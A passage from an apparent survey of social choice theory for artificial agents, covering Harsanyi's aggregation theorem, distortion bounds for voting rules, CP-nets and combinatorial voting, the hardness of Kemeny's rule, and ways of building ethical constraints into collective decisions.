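If one unit of welfare moves from Ben to Ana, the total stays the same, so Ana's gain on the right-hand side must equal Ben's loss. This holds whatever level Ben started from, so a unit of welfare must always be worth the same amount to him, and likewise to Ana. Each gᵢ is therefore a straight line, and an agent's welfare and its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility differ only in their zero point and unit. This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a utilitarian should accept Harsanyi's conditions. A critic can still say that a utilitarian who cares about welfare has no reason to respect Ana's dislike of gambling, and so should reject condition 3.

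Greaves replies that the objection has less content than it seems to. It assumes that "well-being" already had a precise numerical meaning, which Harsanyi then confused with something else. She argues that before decision theory the word was somewhat indeterminate, so nothing settled whether the motorway gave Ana half or three-tenths of the well-being that the coast did. In her view, Harsanyi was entitled to make the word precise and then ask whether utilitarianism, in that sense, was true. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he didn't think it rescued Harsanyi's interpretation.

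None of these replies shows that the weights should be equal. Greaves concedes this to the critics, and Fleurbaey and Mongin also claim only a weighted sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for very large populations, which doesn't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each agent's utility is independently meaningful. In the three-agent example, giving agent 3 a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling that agent's numbers. X, Y and Z each come first under some set of positive weights, so Harsanyi's theorem isn't enough to choose between them.

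### Normalising and exaggerating

One way to fix the weights is by convention. Range normalisation rescales each agent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Agents 1 and 2 then give X, Y and Z the values 1, 0 and 0.6, agent 3 gives them 0, 1 and 0.6, and X wins with a total of 2. Unit-sum normalisation instead makes each agent's utilities add up to 1, which gives totals of 0.87 for X, 1.06 for Y and 1.07 for Z, so Z wins. Both conventions treat the agents equally but ignore the possibility that one agent has far more at stake than the others.

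Normalising also violates independence. Suppose we add a fourth option W with utilities (0, 0, 1), which every agent likes less than Z. W is now the worst option for agents 1 and 2, so under range normalisation they value Y at 0.5 and Z at 0.8. X and Y total 2 each and Z totals 2.2, so Z replaces X as the winner.

Agents can gain by misreporting their preferences under each of these rules. If the rule adds up the reported numbers, agent 3 can get its favourite, Y, by claiming that Y is worth 50. Maximin rewards agents for understating their utilities. Agent 1 can claim that Y is worth nothing to it, which moves the choice from Y to Z and raises its true utility from 5 to 8. Under the Nash rule, agent 3 gains nothing by scaling up all its numbers, but it can get Y instead of Z by reporting that Z is worth only 1.

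Normalisation limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. With range normalisation and the original three options, agent 3 can report Z at 1 instead of 0.6, which raises Z's total to 2.2 and puts it ahead of X. Agent 1 can undo this by reporting Z at 0. If everyone votes this way, all scores are zeros and ones, and the rule becomes approval voting. Gibbard's 1973 proof also covers numerical ballots, so if three or more options can win, every deterministic rule of this kind either is open to strategic misreporting or has a dictator.

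Payments can discourage agents from exaggerating their preferences. Suppose agents report their preferences as amounts of money, and each pays for the loss that its report causes the others. If agent 3 gets Y chosen by claiming to value it at 50, the other two get 10 in total instead of the 20 they would have had from X. Agent 3 must then pay 10 for an option it values at 5. The second-price auction works on the same principle. But this makes money the common scale, and a rich agent's wishes count for more.

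### What a rule loses by seeing only rankings

Most rules use only rankings because agents may exaggerate numerical strengths of preference, and many would find them hard to state anyway. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure how much is lost by using only rankings. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes this measure as the worst-case loss from limited information about preferences.

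Suppose 51 agents value P at 0.51 and Q at 0.49, while 49 agents value Q at 1 and P at 0. Majority rule picks P, whose total utility is 26.01. Q's total is 73.99, or 2.84 times as much. The distortion of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take,

(total utility of the best option) ÷ (total utility of the option the rule picks),

over all profiles and all utilities that fit them. For majority rule between two options, with each agent's utilities adding up to 1, it is 3. At least half the agents prefer the winner and value it at 0.5 or more, so the winner gets at least a quarter of all the utility and the loser at most three-quarters.

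Some normalisation of utilities is necessary. Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that multiplying one agent's utilities by a million leaves the rankings unchanged, so without normalisation the rankings don't show whose ballot matters most. If each agent's utilities sum to 1 and there are m options, plurality has a distortion of at most m², because its winner has at least 1/m of the first places and each first place is worth at least 1/m. No rule that returns a single option can improve on the order of m².

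Borda and the Condorcet rules do much worse in this model. Suppose three agents have different favourites and all rank a fourth option second. The fourth option beats every rival by 2 to 1 and also wins the Borda count. But if each agent values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, the winner's total utility is zero and the distortion is infinite. Adopting plurality for this reason would be rash, because the result depends on all-or-nothing utilities, which may be unusual. Choosing by lottery reduces the best possible distortion to the order of √m, where m is the number of options. With 100 options, the distortion falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 10.

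### Agents and options in space

In a different model, agents and options are points in an unknown space. The distance between an agent and an option measures how bad the option is for that agent, so agents rank closer options higher. Distortion is now the agents' total distance to the chosen option divided by the smallest total for any option. The distances put all agents on a common scale, so this model needs no normalisation.

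In this setting, the total distance from the agents to a Condorcet winner is at most three times the minimum. Let a be the Condorcet winner, b the option with the smallest total distance, and D the distance between a and b. At least half of the n agents are no further from a than from b, so each of them is at least D/2 from b. The total distance to b is therefore at least nD/4. Choosing a instead of b adds no distance for those agents and at most D for each of the others, who make up at most half the group. The total increase is therefore at most nD/2, which is no more than twice the total distance to b.

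No deterministic rule can guarantee a total distance less than 3 times the minimum. Suppose two agents disagree about a and b, which are a distance D apart, and the rule picks b. The agent who prefers a may be exactly at a, with the other agent halfway between the options. The total distance is then 0.5D to a and 1.5D to b. If the rule picks a, the reverse arrangement gives the same ratio. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of D, only twice the minimum.

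In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proved a bound of 5 for Copeland's rule and conjectured that some rule could achieve 3 even when there is no Condorcet winner. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with a bound of 4.236 in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved the conjecture in 2020.

Plurality Veto, a simpler rule by Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe, also achieves 3. Each option starts with one point for every first place. The agents then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have any, and the last option to lose its points wins. In the 55-agent profile, A starts with 18 points but 37 agents rank it last, so it can't win. D wins if the agents take turns in column order, from left to right, and E wins if they go in reverse. The guarantee of 3 holds for any order.

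Lotteries do better. Random dictatorship has a distortion just below 3, and no rule got clearly below that until 2024, when one reached 2.753. In 2026, Fabian Frank (*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*) and Qilin Ye independently reached 2.5. Shah then reached 2.1441, and Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound to 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264. Shah obtained his proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the same model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis, part of which they verified by computer.

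The new rules come from two-player games. In one, each player names an option, and a randomly drawn agent picks the one it prefers. A player's best mixed strategy is a lottery over the options, called a maximal lottery. It gives each option in Condorcet's cycle a one-third chance, and it always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one. In another version, one player draws two options from its lottery and the other names a single challenger. The first player's best lottery has a distortion of 7/3, which Cai and colleagues lower by changing how strongly the game rewards that player for pleasing each agent. Organisations that dislike lotteries might prefer the rule in Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, which draws the winner from a short fixed list with equal chances and has a distortion slightly below 3.

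| What the rule sees | Best guarantee for a single option | Best guarantee for a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings, unit-sum utilities | order of m² | order of √m |
| Rankings, distances | 3 | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |
| Pairwise vote shares only, distances | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |

The last row comes from Lin and Wang's *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), which also lists 2.1248 as the best bound for lotteries. Copeland, minimax and Borda use only pairwise vote shares, so none of them can match Plurality Veto's guarantee.

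The distortion a rule can guarantee also depends on whether voters see all the candidates before choosing. A hiring committee, for example, may see applicants one at a time and be unable to return to anyone it has rejected. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, show that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below √13 (about 3.61) in this setting, and give one that guarantees at most 4.236.

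These figures describe the worst case, so they don't predict how much a typical decision loses. They also depend heavily on the model. Plurality is about as good as a deterministic rule can be with unit-sum utilities, but its distortion grows with the number of options in the distance-based model. Gkatzelis, Mohamad Latifian and Shah designed rules that come close to the best guarantee in both models, which helps a group that doesn't know which model fits.

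A group can ask for a few numbers in addition to the rankings. Shah describes work with Soroush Ebadian in which each agent states its exact utility for a handful of options. When there are at least as many agents as options, two such questions per agent reduce the distortion to roughly the order of √m, and three reduce it to roughly the order of ∛m. But these bounds assume honest answers, and agents can exaggerate in response to each added question.

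## What if the options are too many to rank, or combine several decisions?

Every rule so far works only if the list of options is short enough for agents to rank or score. Greene and colleagues warn that artificial agents often choose among combinations of features, which can be far too numerous to rank or score, and that the agents' preferences may be incomplete. An agent's preference about one feature can also depend on another feature, whereas the questions in a multi-issue election are usually independent. The system also has to compute its decisions, and social choice theory traditionally paid little attention to how much computation this takes.

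The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty yes/no features make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 options. *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains* (Lang and Xia, 2009) uses the example of a menu with a first course, main course, dessert and wine. With six choices for each part, there are 1,296 possible menus. Twenty people can be divided into pairs in 654,729,075 ways. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) studies groups that must agree on one such pairing when each agent cares about all the pairs.

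### Voting on each part separately

An obvious shortcut is to vote on each feature separately. Suppose three agents are deciding which of projects A, B and C to fund, and there is money for two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every agent asks for something affordable, but each project passes by 2 to 1 and the group can't pay for all three.

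A bigger budget might not help. Suppose each agent gains 1 from each project it wants and loses 3 from the one it doesn't. Separate votes then approve all three projects, which leaves all three agents at −1, while doing nothing would leave them at 0. This happens even though no agent's opinion of one project depends on the others.

Under some constraints, separate majority votes on yes/no issues always produce a feasible outcome if every ballot is feasible. Suppose the only rule is that A and B can't both go ahead because they need the same site. If a majority wanted A and a majority wanted B, at least one agent would belong to both, and that agent's own ballot would break the rule. *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes* (Grandi, Luo and colleagues, 2014) uses the general result that this guarantee holds only if the constraints amount to a list of conditions that each involve at most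 two issues. A budget for one project meets this requirement because it only forbids pairs of projects, but a budget for two forbids a triple, and three majorities may have no member in common.

They must have one if each includes more than two-thirds of the agents, because each then leaves out fewer than a third. The group could therefore require more than two-thirds support for every project, but in this example it would then fund nothing.

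### Judgments instead of preferences

The same problem arises when a group votes on what is true. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant did what it forbade. The defendant is liable if and only if both claims are true. One judge accepts both claims and finds the defendant liable. Another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what it forbade, so both reject liability. Each claim has majority support, but a majority also rejects liability. The court will therefore find the defendant liable if it votes on the claims and derives the verdict from them, but not liable if it votes on the verdict directly.

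This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares it with the problems of preference aggregation. List and Pettit had proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, treats agents alike, and decides each proposition by the same rule, using only the judgments on that proposition. The last condition resembles Arrow's independence condition.

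Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, with the claims "a is better than b", "b is better than c" and "c is better than a" in place of the three projects. An agent who ranks a b c answers yes, yes, no. One who ranks c a b answers yes, no, yes, and one who ranks b c a answers no, yes, yes. These are the three ballots in the table above, and the requirement that a ranking not be circular takes the place of the budget.

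Restricting the profiles can avoid the dilemma, as List (2002) shows in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. Suppose an odd number of agents can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. The middle agent is then in every majority, so the group's judgments match that agent's and are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way because each is alone in one of the three votes and would need one of the line's two ends.

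### Ways to vote on combinations

*Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2024) lists five alternatives to voting on each issue separately. A group can vote on whole combinations, or only on a short list of combinations chosen beforehand. It can ask for each agent's favourite combination and apply a more sophisticated rule to the answers. It can also vote on the issues in sequence, or collect compact descriptions of the agents' preferences.

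Voting on whole combinations works if there are only a few. If a dozen agents use plurality to choose among a million options, each may vote for a different one. A short list avoids this but gives a lot of power to whoever writes it.

If voters report only their favourites, the group could choose the feasible combination that disagrees with the ballots in the fewest places. For the three projects, funding any two produces four disagreements, funding one produces five and funding none produces six, so the three affordable pairs tie. This result is sensible, but similar rules can require a lot of computation. *On the Tractability Landscape of the Conditional Minisum Approval Voting Rule* (2024) studies a rule in which voters' approvals on one issue can depend on other issues, and finds that computing the winner is prohibitively hard even in restricted cases.

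### Describing preferences with a CP-net

A CP-net describes an agent's preferences over combinations without listing them all. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, build it from statements about one feature at a time, each of which applies when everything else stays the same. Suppose the planner has to choose a road and a speed:

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
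| Road | none | motorway over country road |
| Speed | on the motorway | fast over slow |
| Speed | on the country road | slow over fast |

The CP-net also includes an arrow from road to speed, because the preferred speed depends on the road.

To compare two options, we change one feature at a time. The planner prefers driving fast on the motorway to driving slowly there, driving slowly on the motorway to driving slowly on the country road, and driving slowly on the country road to driving fast there. These three preferences rank all four options. But if the planner preferred to drive fast on both roads, its CP-net wouldn't show whether a slow motorway trip was better than a fast country one, so the two options would be incomparable.

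If each of 20 yes/no features depends on at most two others, a CP-net needs at most four statements per feature, or 80 in total. When the dependencies don't form a loop, finding the agent's favourite option is easy. We choose the preferred values of the features that depend on nothing, then set each remaining feature once the features it depends on are set. Even then, comparing two arbitrary options is NP-hard, and Grandi and colleagues note that the chain of single-feature changes between them can be exponentially long. A rule such as Borda, which needs the position of every option, therefore loses much of the benefit of the compact description.

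### One feature at a time

Lang and Xia study a rule that avoids these comparisons. The agents vote on one feature, learn the result, and then vote on the next. Suppose Ana and Ben join the planner with these preferences:

| | Ana | Planner | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | motorway, slow | motorway, fast | country, slow |
| Second | country, slow | motorway, slow | country, fast |
| Third | motorway, fast | country, slow | motorway, fast |
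| Fourth | country, fast | country, fast | motorway, slow |

The motorway wins the first vote by 2 to 1. The planner and Ben prefer to drive fast on the motorway, so fast wins by 2 to 1.

This works smoothly because no agent's preference between the roads depends on the speed, so nobody has to guess the speed when voting on the road. In general, there must be an order of the features in which no agent's preference about a feature depends on a later feature. The agents' CP-nets can otherwise differ, and every order that meets this condition gives the same result.

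If the features are all yes/no and each is decided by majority vote, sequential voting picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner beats every option that differs from it in a single feature, so each of its values wins when that feature is put to a vote. Sequential voting also never picks an option that loses to every other option. If the rules used for the separate features are all anonymous, the sequence as a whole is too, and the same holds for consistency.

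Using a Pareto efficient rule on each issue does not guarantee a Pareto efficient combination, as the three projects showed. Lang and Xia cite a theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Lewis Kornhauser that, with three or more issues, any rule that decides issue by issue can produce a Pareto inefficient outcome unless it is a dictatorship.

Sequential majority voting isn't strategy-proof either. If Ana votes honestly for the motorway, she gets her third choice, a fast motorway trip. If she votes for the country road instead, it wins with Ben's support, everyone then prefers to drive slowly, and she gets her second choice. She benefits from voting falsely even though her own preferences about road and speed don't depend on each other, because other agents' preferences do.

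More serious problems arise when no suitable order exists. In another example from Lang and Xia, five agents consider building a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two of them rank the options, from best to worst, as only the pool, only the court, neither, and both. Two others have the same ranking with pool and court swapped. The fifth likes both best, and prefers only the pool to only the court. Four agents therefore can't say whether they want the pool without knowing whether the court will be built. If each agent votes for the projects in their favourite option, both projects pass by 3 to 2, which is the worst outcome for four of the agents.

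Voting in sequence prevents that result here, but the outcome now depends on the order. If the pool comes first, it passes 3 to 2. Only the fifth agent still wants the court, so the group builds just the pool. If the court comes first, the group builds just the court, although three of the five agents prefer the pool. With three interdependent issues, sequential voting can choose an option that every agent ranks below half of all the options.

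How often a suitable order exists depends on the agents' preferences. The condition is much weaker than separability, which requires that no preference depend on any other feature. Suppose the group votes first on a yes/no feature and then on one with ten values. By Lang and Xia's formulas, at least 180 times as many rankings meet their condition as are separable. But only one in 512 of all possible rankings meets it, because the agent has to prefer the same answer to the yes/no question whichever of the ten values is chosen. Real preferences aren't random, and many decisions have a natural order, such as choosing the main course before the wine. Still, Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2008), in *Voting on Multiattribute Domains with Cyclic Preferential Dependencies*, call the restriction severe and allow agents to report CP-nets with loops. Agents may then have to report exponentially long tables,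 and finding the winner also takes a lot of computation.

### When some combinations are impossible

Often some combinations don't exist. A couple choosing a car may like red and diesel, but the dealer may have no red diesel car. Grandi and colleagues add such constraints to sequential voting.

They first identify cases where ordinary majority voting is sure to produce a feasible option. If every constraint links only two yes/no features and no agent's preference on one feature depends on another, it is enough that each agent's favourite option is feasible. If preferences do depend on other features, the agents' CP-nets must reflect the constraints. For example, if fast driving is impossible on the country road, each agent's preferred speed must depend on the road, and each agent must prefer to drive slowly on the country road.

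If agents' CP-nets don't meet these conditions, the procedure checks the constraints before each vote and removes every value that can no longer be part of a feasible option. In the three-project example, A and B pass, and the group then has to reject C. The group stays within its budget, but whichever project is voted on last is rejected. The agents also vote on A without considering that approving it may rule out C, since a CP-net represents only what they prefer when everything else stays the same.

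Removing the impossible values is fast when the constraints link pairs of features without forming loops. With more complicated constraints, the procedure may reach a feature with no possible value left and have to overturn an earlier vote.

### Missing and incomparable preferences

Sometimes a group must decide before all the ballots are complete. For this case, Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the concepts of possible and necessary winners in 2005. An option is a possible winner if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a necessary winner if it wins under all of them.

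Suppose the four agents who rank E B D C A in the 55-agent profile haven't voted yet. Under plurality, A has 18 first places and B has 12. Four more votes can't close the gap, so A is already the necessary winner. Under Borda, the other 51 ballots give D 128 points, E 118, C 103, B 89 and A 72. The four missing ballots can add at most 16 points to any option, so only D and E are possible winners. The group can stop collecting ballots as soon as it finds a necessary winner, and until then it can drop options that can't win.

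Under Borda, testing for a necessary winner is easy. For each rival in turn, we assume the completion that is worst for the option against that rival and check whether the option still beats it. Testing for a possible winner is NP-hard, because a single completion has to stop all the rivals from beating the option. It remains NP-hard when only two ballots are missing, but if only one is missing, the place-by-place method from the discussion of manipulation solves the problem.

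Incomparability is a different problem, since an agent who finds two options incomparable has no hidden preference to fill in. Rossi, Venable and Walsh extend Arrow's theorem to such agents in *Aggregating preferences cannot be fair*, under certain conditions on which preferences the agents and the group may have. Without any such conditions, the group could rank one option above another only when every agent does, and otherwise leave the two incomparable. This rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and independence and has no dictator, but a single dissenting agent can prevent the group from ranking a pair.

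### How much each agent has to report

The rules also differ in how much information each agent must provide. The table shows the amount for each rule with 20 yes/no features, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question.

| What each agent reports | Bits |
|---|---|
| Its favourite option | 20 |
| One vote per feature, in sequence | 20 |
| A CP-net with at most two dependencies per feature | up to 80, plus the arrows |
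| Approval or disapproval of every option | 1,048,576 |
| A full ranking | about 19.5 million |

A full ranking of a million combinations takes up about 2.4 megabytes, which a computer can send almost instantly. The difficulty is forming the preferences. The planner could score every combination with its formula, but Ana couldn't rank them all in a lifetime.

Voting on each feature in turn takes no more bits than naming a favourite but is more informative, because the agents can respond to each result. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2005 that Borda and Copeland need about as much communication in the worst case as sending full rankings. Instant-runoff can use far less, because an agent needs to name a new favourite only when its current one is eliminated.

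### Rules with winners that are hard to compute

Some rules are hard to compute even when every agent completely ranks a moderate number of options. One is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding this ranking is NP-hard.

Finding a best ranking under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with three agents, though with two agents either ballot is a best ranking. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard with four agents and asked whether it is also NP-hard with three. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that it is. The language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof's main construction in roughly four hours, building on one it had found for five agents. Peters simplified the construction, and he and Claude models formalised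 its correctness in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved the same result independently.

Both proofs start from a problem known to be hard, dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. In Peters's version, each point becomes a block of options with two equally good internal orders, one for each side. Each link becomes two more options, which cause fewer disagreements when the link's ends are on different sides. The best ranking gives the best division, so a fast method for Kemeny's rule would also solve the network problem quickly.

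Madarasi also shows that the difficulty begins at two-thirds support. If more than two-thirds of the agents agree on the order of every pair, there can be no majority cycle, for the same reason that a two-thirds threshold keeps the three projects within budget. The majority ranking is then the Kemeny ranking, and a computer can find it quickly. If support can be as low as two-thirds, finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and even checking that a proposed ranking is the best one is hard. An agent can refute a wrong result by presenting a better ranking, but there is probably no general way to give a short proof that a correct result is correct.

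Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed another rule in 1876. It picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. In the 19-agent cycle, Y needs one swap, X four and Z five, so Y wins. Bartholdi and colleagues showed that computing the number of swaps an option needs is NP-hard. In 1997 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe found the exact difficulty of identifying a Dodgson winner. A fast method would need the answers to a batch of NP problems at once, as would a fast method for finding a Kemeny winner.

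Real elections are usually much easier than these results suggest. In the 55-agent profile, the pairwise majorities already form the ranking E D C B A, so Kemeny's rule needs no search. If there are cycles, a computer can often split the options into two groups such that every option in the first beats every option in the second. It can then order each group separately and place the first group on top. The difficulty therefore depends more on the size of the largest group of options linked by cycles than on the total number of options. For Dodgson's rule, Christopher Homan and Lane Hemaspaandra showed that a simple method almost always finds the winner of a random election if agents greatly outnumber options.

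An exact search is practical when a tangle has a moderate number of options. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) uses a table with one entry for each subset of the options. To order a subset, the program tries each option in last place and looks up the best order of the rest. Twenty options need about a million entries, which a computer can handle easily, but forty would need about a trillion. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) first shrinks larger problems by proving that certain pairs of options must appear in a particular order in the best ranking. It uses only whole-number arithmetic in these proofs because commercial solvers such as Gurobi can make rounding errors.

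When exact methods take too long, a group can use an approximation. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) lists several with known guarantees. Minimising how far options move from their places on the ballots gives a ranking with at most twice as many disagreements with the ballots as the best ranking, and ordering options by their Borda scores gives at most five times as many.

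These approximation guarantees are more useful for combining search results than for electing a winner. In the 55-agent profile, the Kemeny ranking has 194 disagreements with the ballots and the Borda ranking, D E C B A, has 195. The Borda ranking has about half a percent more disagreements, but it puts D first instead of E.

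## How can ethical principles and safety limits enter a collective choice?

Every rule so far uses only the participating agents' preferences. If most of them want an option that would injure a bystander, the rule may well choose it, because the bystander has no vote. Greene and colleagues raised this concern about groups of people and machines. They asked whether a group could represent its ethical principles as the preferences of an additional "dummy" agent, or whether principles need different treatment.

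Suppose that A is impermissible in the 55-agent profile and that the group uses plurality. A has 18 first places, B 12, C 10, D 9 and E 6, so without a safeguard the group adopts A.

### An extra agent or a filter

Suppose the group adds an agent to stand for the principle. The principle forbids only A, so it gives the new agent no reason to back one of the other options over the rest. If the agent backs B, B gets 13 votes and A still wins. The new ballot would need a weight of seven to bring B to 19 votes, ten to do the same for D, and thirteen for E.

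These weights work only for this profile. If all 55 agents put A first, the extra ballot would have to count as 56. A dummy agent that reliably enforces the principle under plurality therefore needs enough weight to win every vote. That makes it a dictator, so it also decides between permissible options, which the principle does not rank.

A filter removes A, but the group has to decide when to apply it. If the agents vote first and then strike A from the result, B wins as the runner-up. If they strike A first, the 18 ballots that had A on top go to D, which wins with 27 of 55. Striking first seems better here, because the other order gives the 18 agents no influence on the choice among the permissible options and leaves the group with B, which those agents rank last. A majority also prefers D to B, by 29 to 26.

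The order matters for some of the other rules too:

| Rule | Vote, then strike A | Strike A, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | D |
| Two-option runoff | B | D |
| Instant-runoff | C | D |
| Borda | D | D |
| Condorcet rules | E | E |

Under instant-runoff, C wins in this profile, but banning A makes D win. The 18 agents who rank A first rank D second and C fourth, so they would benefit from a ban on their favourite. Whoever decides which options are permissible can therefore also influence which permissible option wins. Borda can be manipulated in the same way, since banning C would make E win. But under a Condorcet rule, banning losing options can't change the result if there is a Condorcet winner.

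Each design violates one of the basic requirements for a rule. A heavily weighted ballot for the principle violates anonymity, and a filter violates neutrality because it treats options differently. The filter is easier to defend, since a principle that forbids A is meant to treat A differently.

The group could also put the principle into each agent's own ranking. In *Moral Preferences*, Rossi sketches a system in which every agent has both an ethical ordering and a preference ordering of the options. The system merges the two and gives priority to the ethical one, so preferences decide only where they are consistent with ethics. If all 55 agents accept that A is impermissible and move it to last place, any Pareto efficient rule will avoid A, because everyone then ranks every other option above it.

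This safeguard works only to the extent that the agents agree. If only four of A's 18 supporters move A to last place, A still wins by 14 votes to D's 13. The safeguard can also fail when a group votes issue by issue, just as three ballots that were each within budget produced a set of projects that exceeded it.

Rossi suggests a form of monotonicity for such systems, under which the collective choice should become more moral if an agent adopts a more moral ranking. Instant-runoff can have the opposite effect because it violates ordinary monotonicity. Agents can sometimes make an objectionable option win by ranking it lower.

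### Hard limits, soft limits and risk

Greene and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which an option either satisfies or violates, from soft constraints, which it can satisfy to different degrees. They would use hard constraints for a few basic ethical "laws". For common-sense morality, they propose prioritized constraints, some of which apply only in certain contexts, and a "conflict resolution engine" for cases where these clash.

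A group can handle soft constraints by giving each a weight and comparing the violations. Suppose the motorway would take Ana, Ben and the planner past a school at closing time, which breaks a principle with weight 5. The coast road would break three minor principles about noise, each with weight 2. The motorway is better if the group adds up the weights (5 against 6), but the coast road is better if the group compares only the worst violations (5 against 2). Strict priorities also favour the coast road, because no number of minor violations can then outweigh a serious one. The group therefore needs an aggregation rule for its principles before it can combine them with anyone's preferences.

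Hard constraints avoid this kind of trade-off but are difficult to apply under uncertainty. Every road carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a constraint that forbids any such risk would keep the car in the garage. For this case, Greene and colleagues propose chance constraints, which cap the probability of a violation:

P(option x violates the principle) ≤ δ.

Suppose the cap δ is 1 percent, and the planner estimates the risk of a dangerous skid at 2 percent on the pass, 0.9 percent on the coast road and 0.1 percent on the motorway. The group rules out the pass and votes on the other two roads.

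The cap treats those two roads as equally acceptable, although one is nine times as risky as the other. It also applies to each trip separately, so a car that takes a 1 percent risk on each of 100 independent trips has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation. The cap also relies on the planner's risk estimates. If its weather model is wrong, the car may exceed the cap without anyone noticing.

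Written rules have a further problem, which Greene and colleagues trace to Aristotle. Applying a rule strictly can lead to an unacceptable result, and sometimes no rule covers the case. Aristotle's answer was a judge with the virtue of equity, who corrects the law in the first situation and supplements it in the second, but that virtue is hard to write down as a constraint.

A machine that follows ethical rules also has to recognise when an action would break them. The rule "don't kill" doesn't specify which of the machine's movements would count as killing. Calculating consequences or imitating a virtuous character is no easier, and "Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems" (2016) says that all three approaches seem to require something like general intelligence. The paper suggests starting with a mixture of agents, some applying simple rules and others making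 limited cost-benefit calculations. A weighting of their judgments would determine what the group does, and the system would learn over time when to trust its own calculations. The idea is based on brain research suggesting that people make both kinds of judgment and then decide which to trust.

### From "fusion" to measuring distances

Greene and colleagues wanted to replace preference aggregation with a "fusion" of constraints, values, ethics and preferences. This fusion would ensure that the agents' preferences are consistent with the system's safety constraints and the agents' moral values, and that those preferences don't override ethical principles. The paper describes what the fusion should achieve but gives no algorithm for it and reports no experiment.

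Some later work addressed the narrower question of how far an agent's preferences are from an ethical standard. In *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, a progress report on the project, Rossi (2017) lists "morality as a distance between preference orderings" among the future directions. She also notes that a central system controlling many self-driving cars may need game theory rather than voting theory.

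*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines such a distance for CP-nets, the compact descriptions of preferences over features. It extends a standard measure that counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. A pair that one CP-net ranks and the other leaves incomparable counts as a partial disagreement. With 20 yes/no features there are about 550 billion pairs, so counting them one by one is impractical. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always determine in polynomial time even whether the distance is zero.

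The researchers therefore define two approximations that a computer can work out from the CP-nets' tables. In their experiments the average error was never more than 10 percent. One of the approximations needs a suitable order of the features, as sequential voting does. The two tables are first expanded so that they list the same dependencies. Each line on which they then disagree adds

2^(f + m − 1 − p)

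reversed pairs, where m is the number of yes/no features, f is the number of features that come later in the order, and p is the number of features on which the preference in that line depends. Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives a distance between 0 and 1.

The planner's CP-net for road and speed is small enough to check by hand. It ranks the motorway first, and ranks fast driving above slow only there. Suppose the ethical CP-net differs only in ranking slow driving above fast on the motorway too. The formula then gives 2^(0 + 2 − 1 − 1) = 1 reversed pair out of the six pairs of outcomes. If the two CP-nets differed only about which road to take, it would give 2^(1 + 2 − 1 − 0) = 4.

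Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how an agent can use this distance. If its preferences are within a set distance of the ethical CP-net, the agent follows them. Otherwise, it goes down its own ranking until it finds an option that a second threshold defines as an acceptable compromise. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports experiments in which conforming to the principles did not significantly reduce decision quality, as measured by the agent's own preferences.

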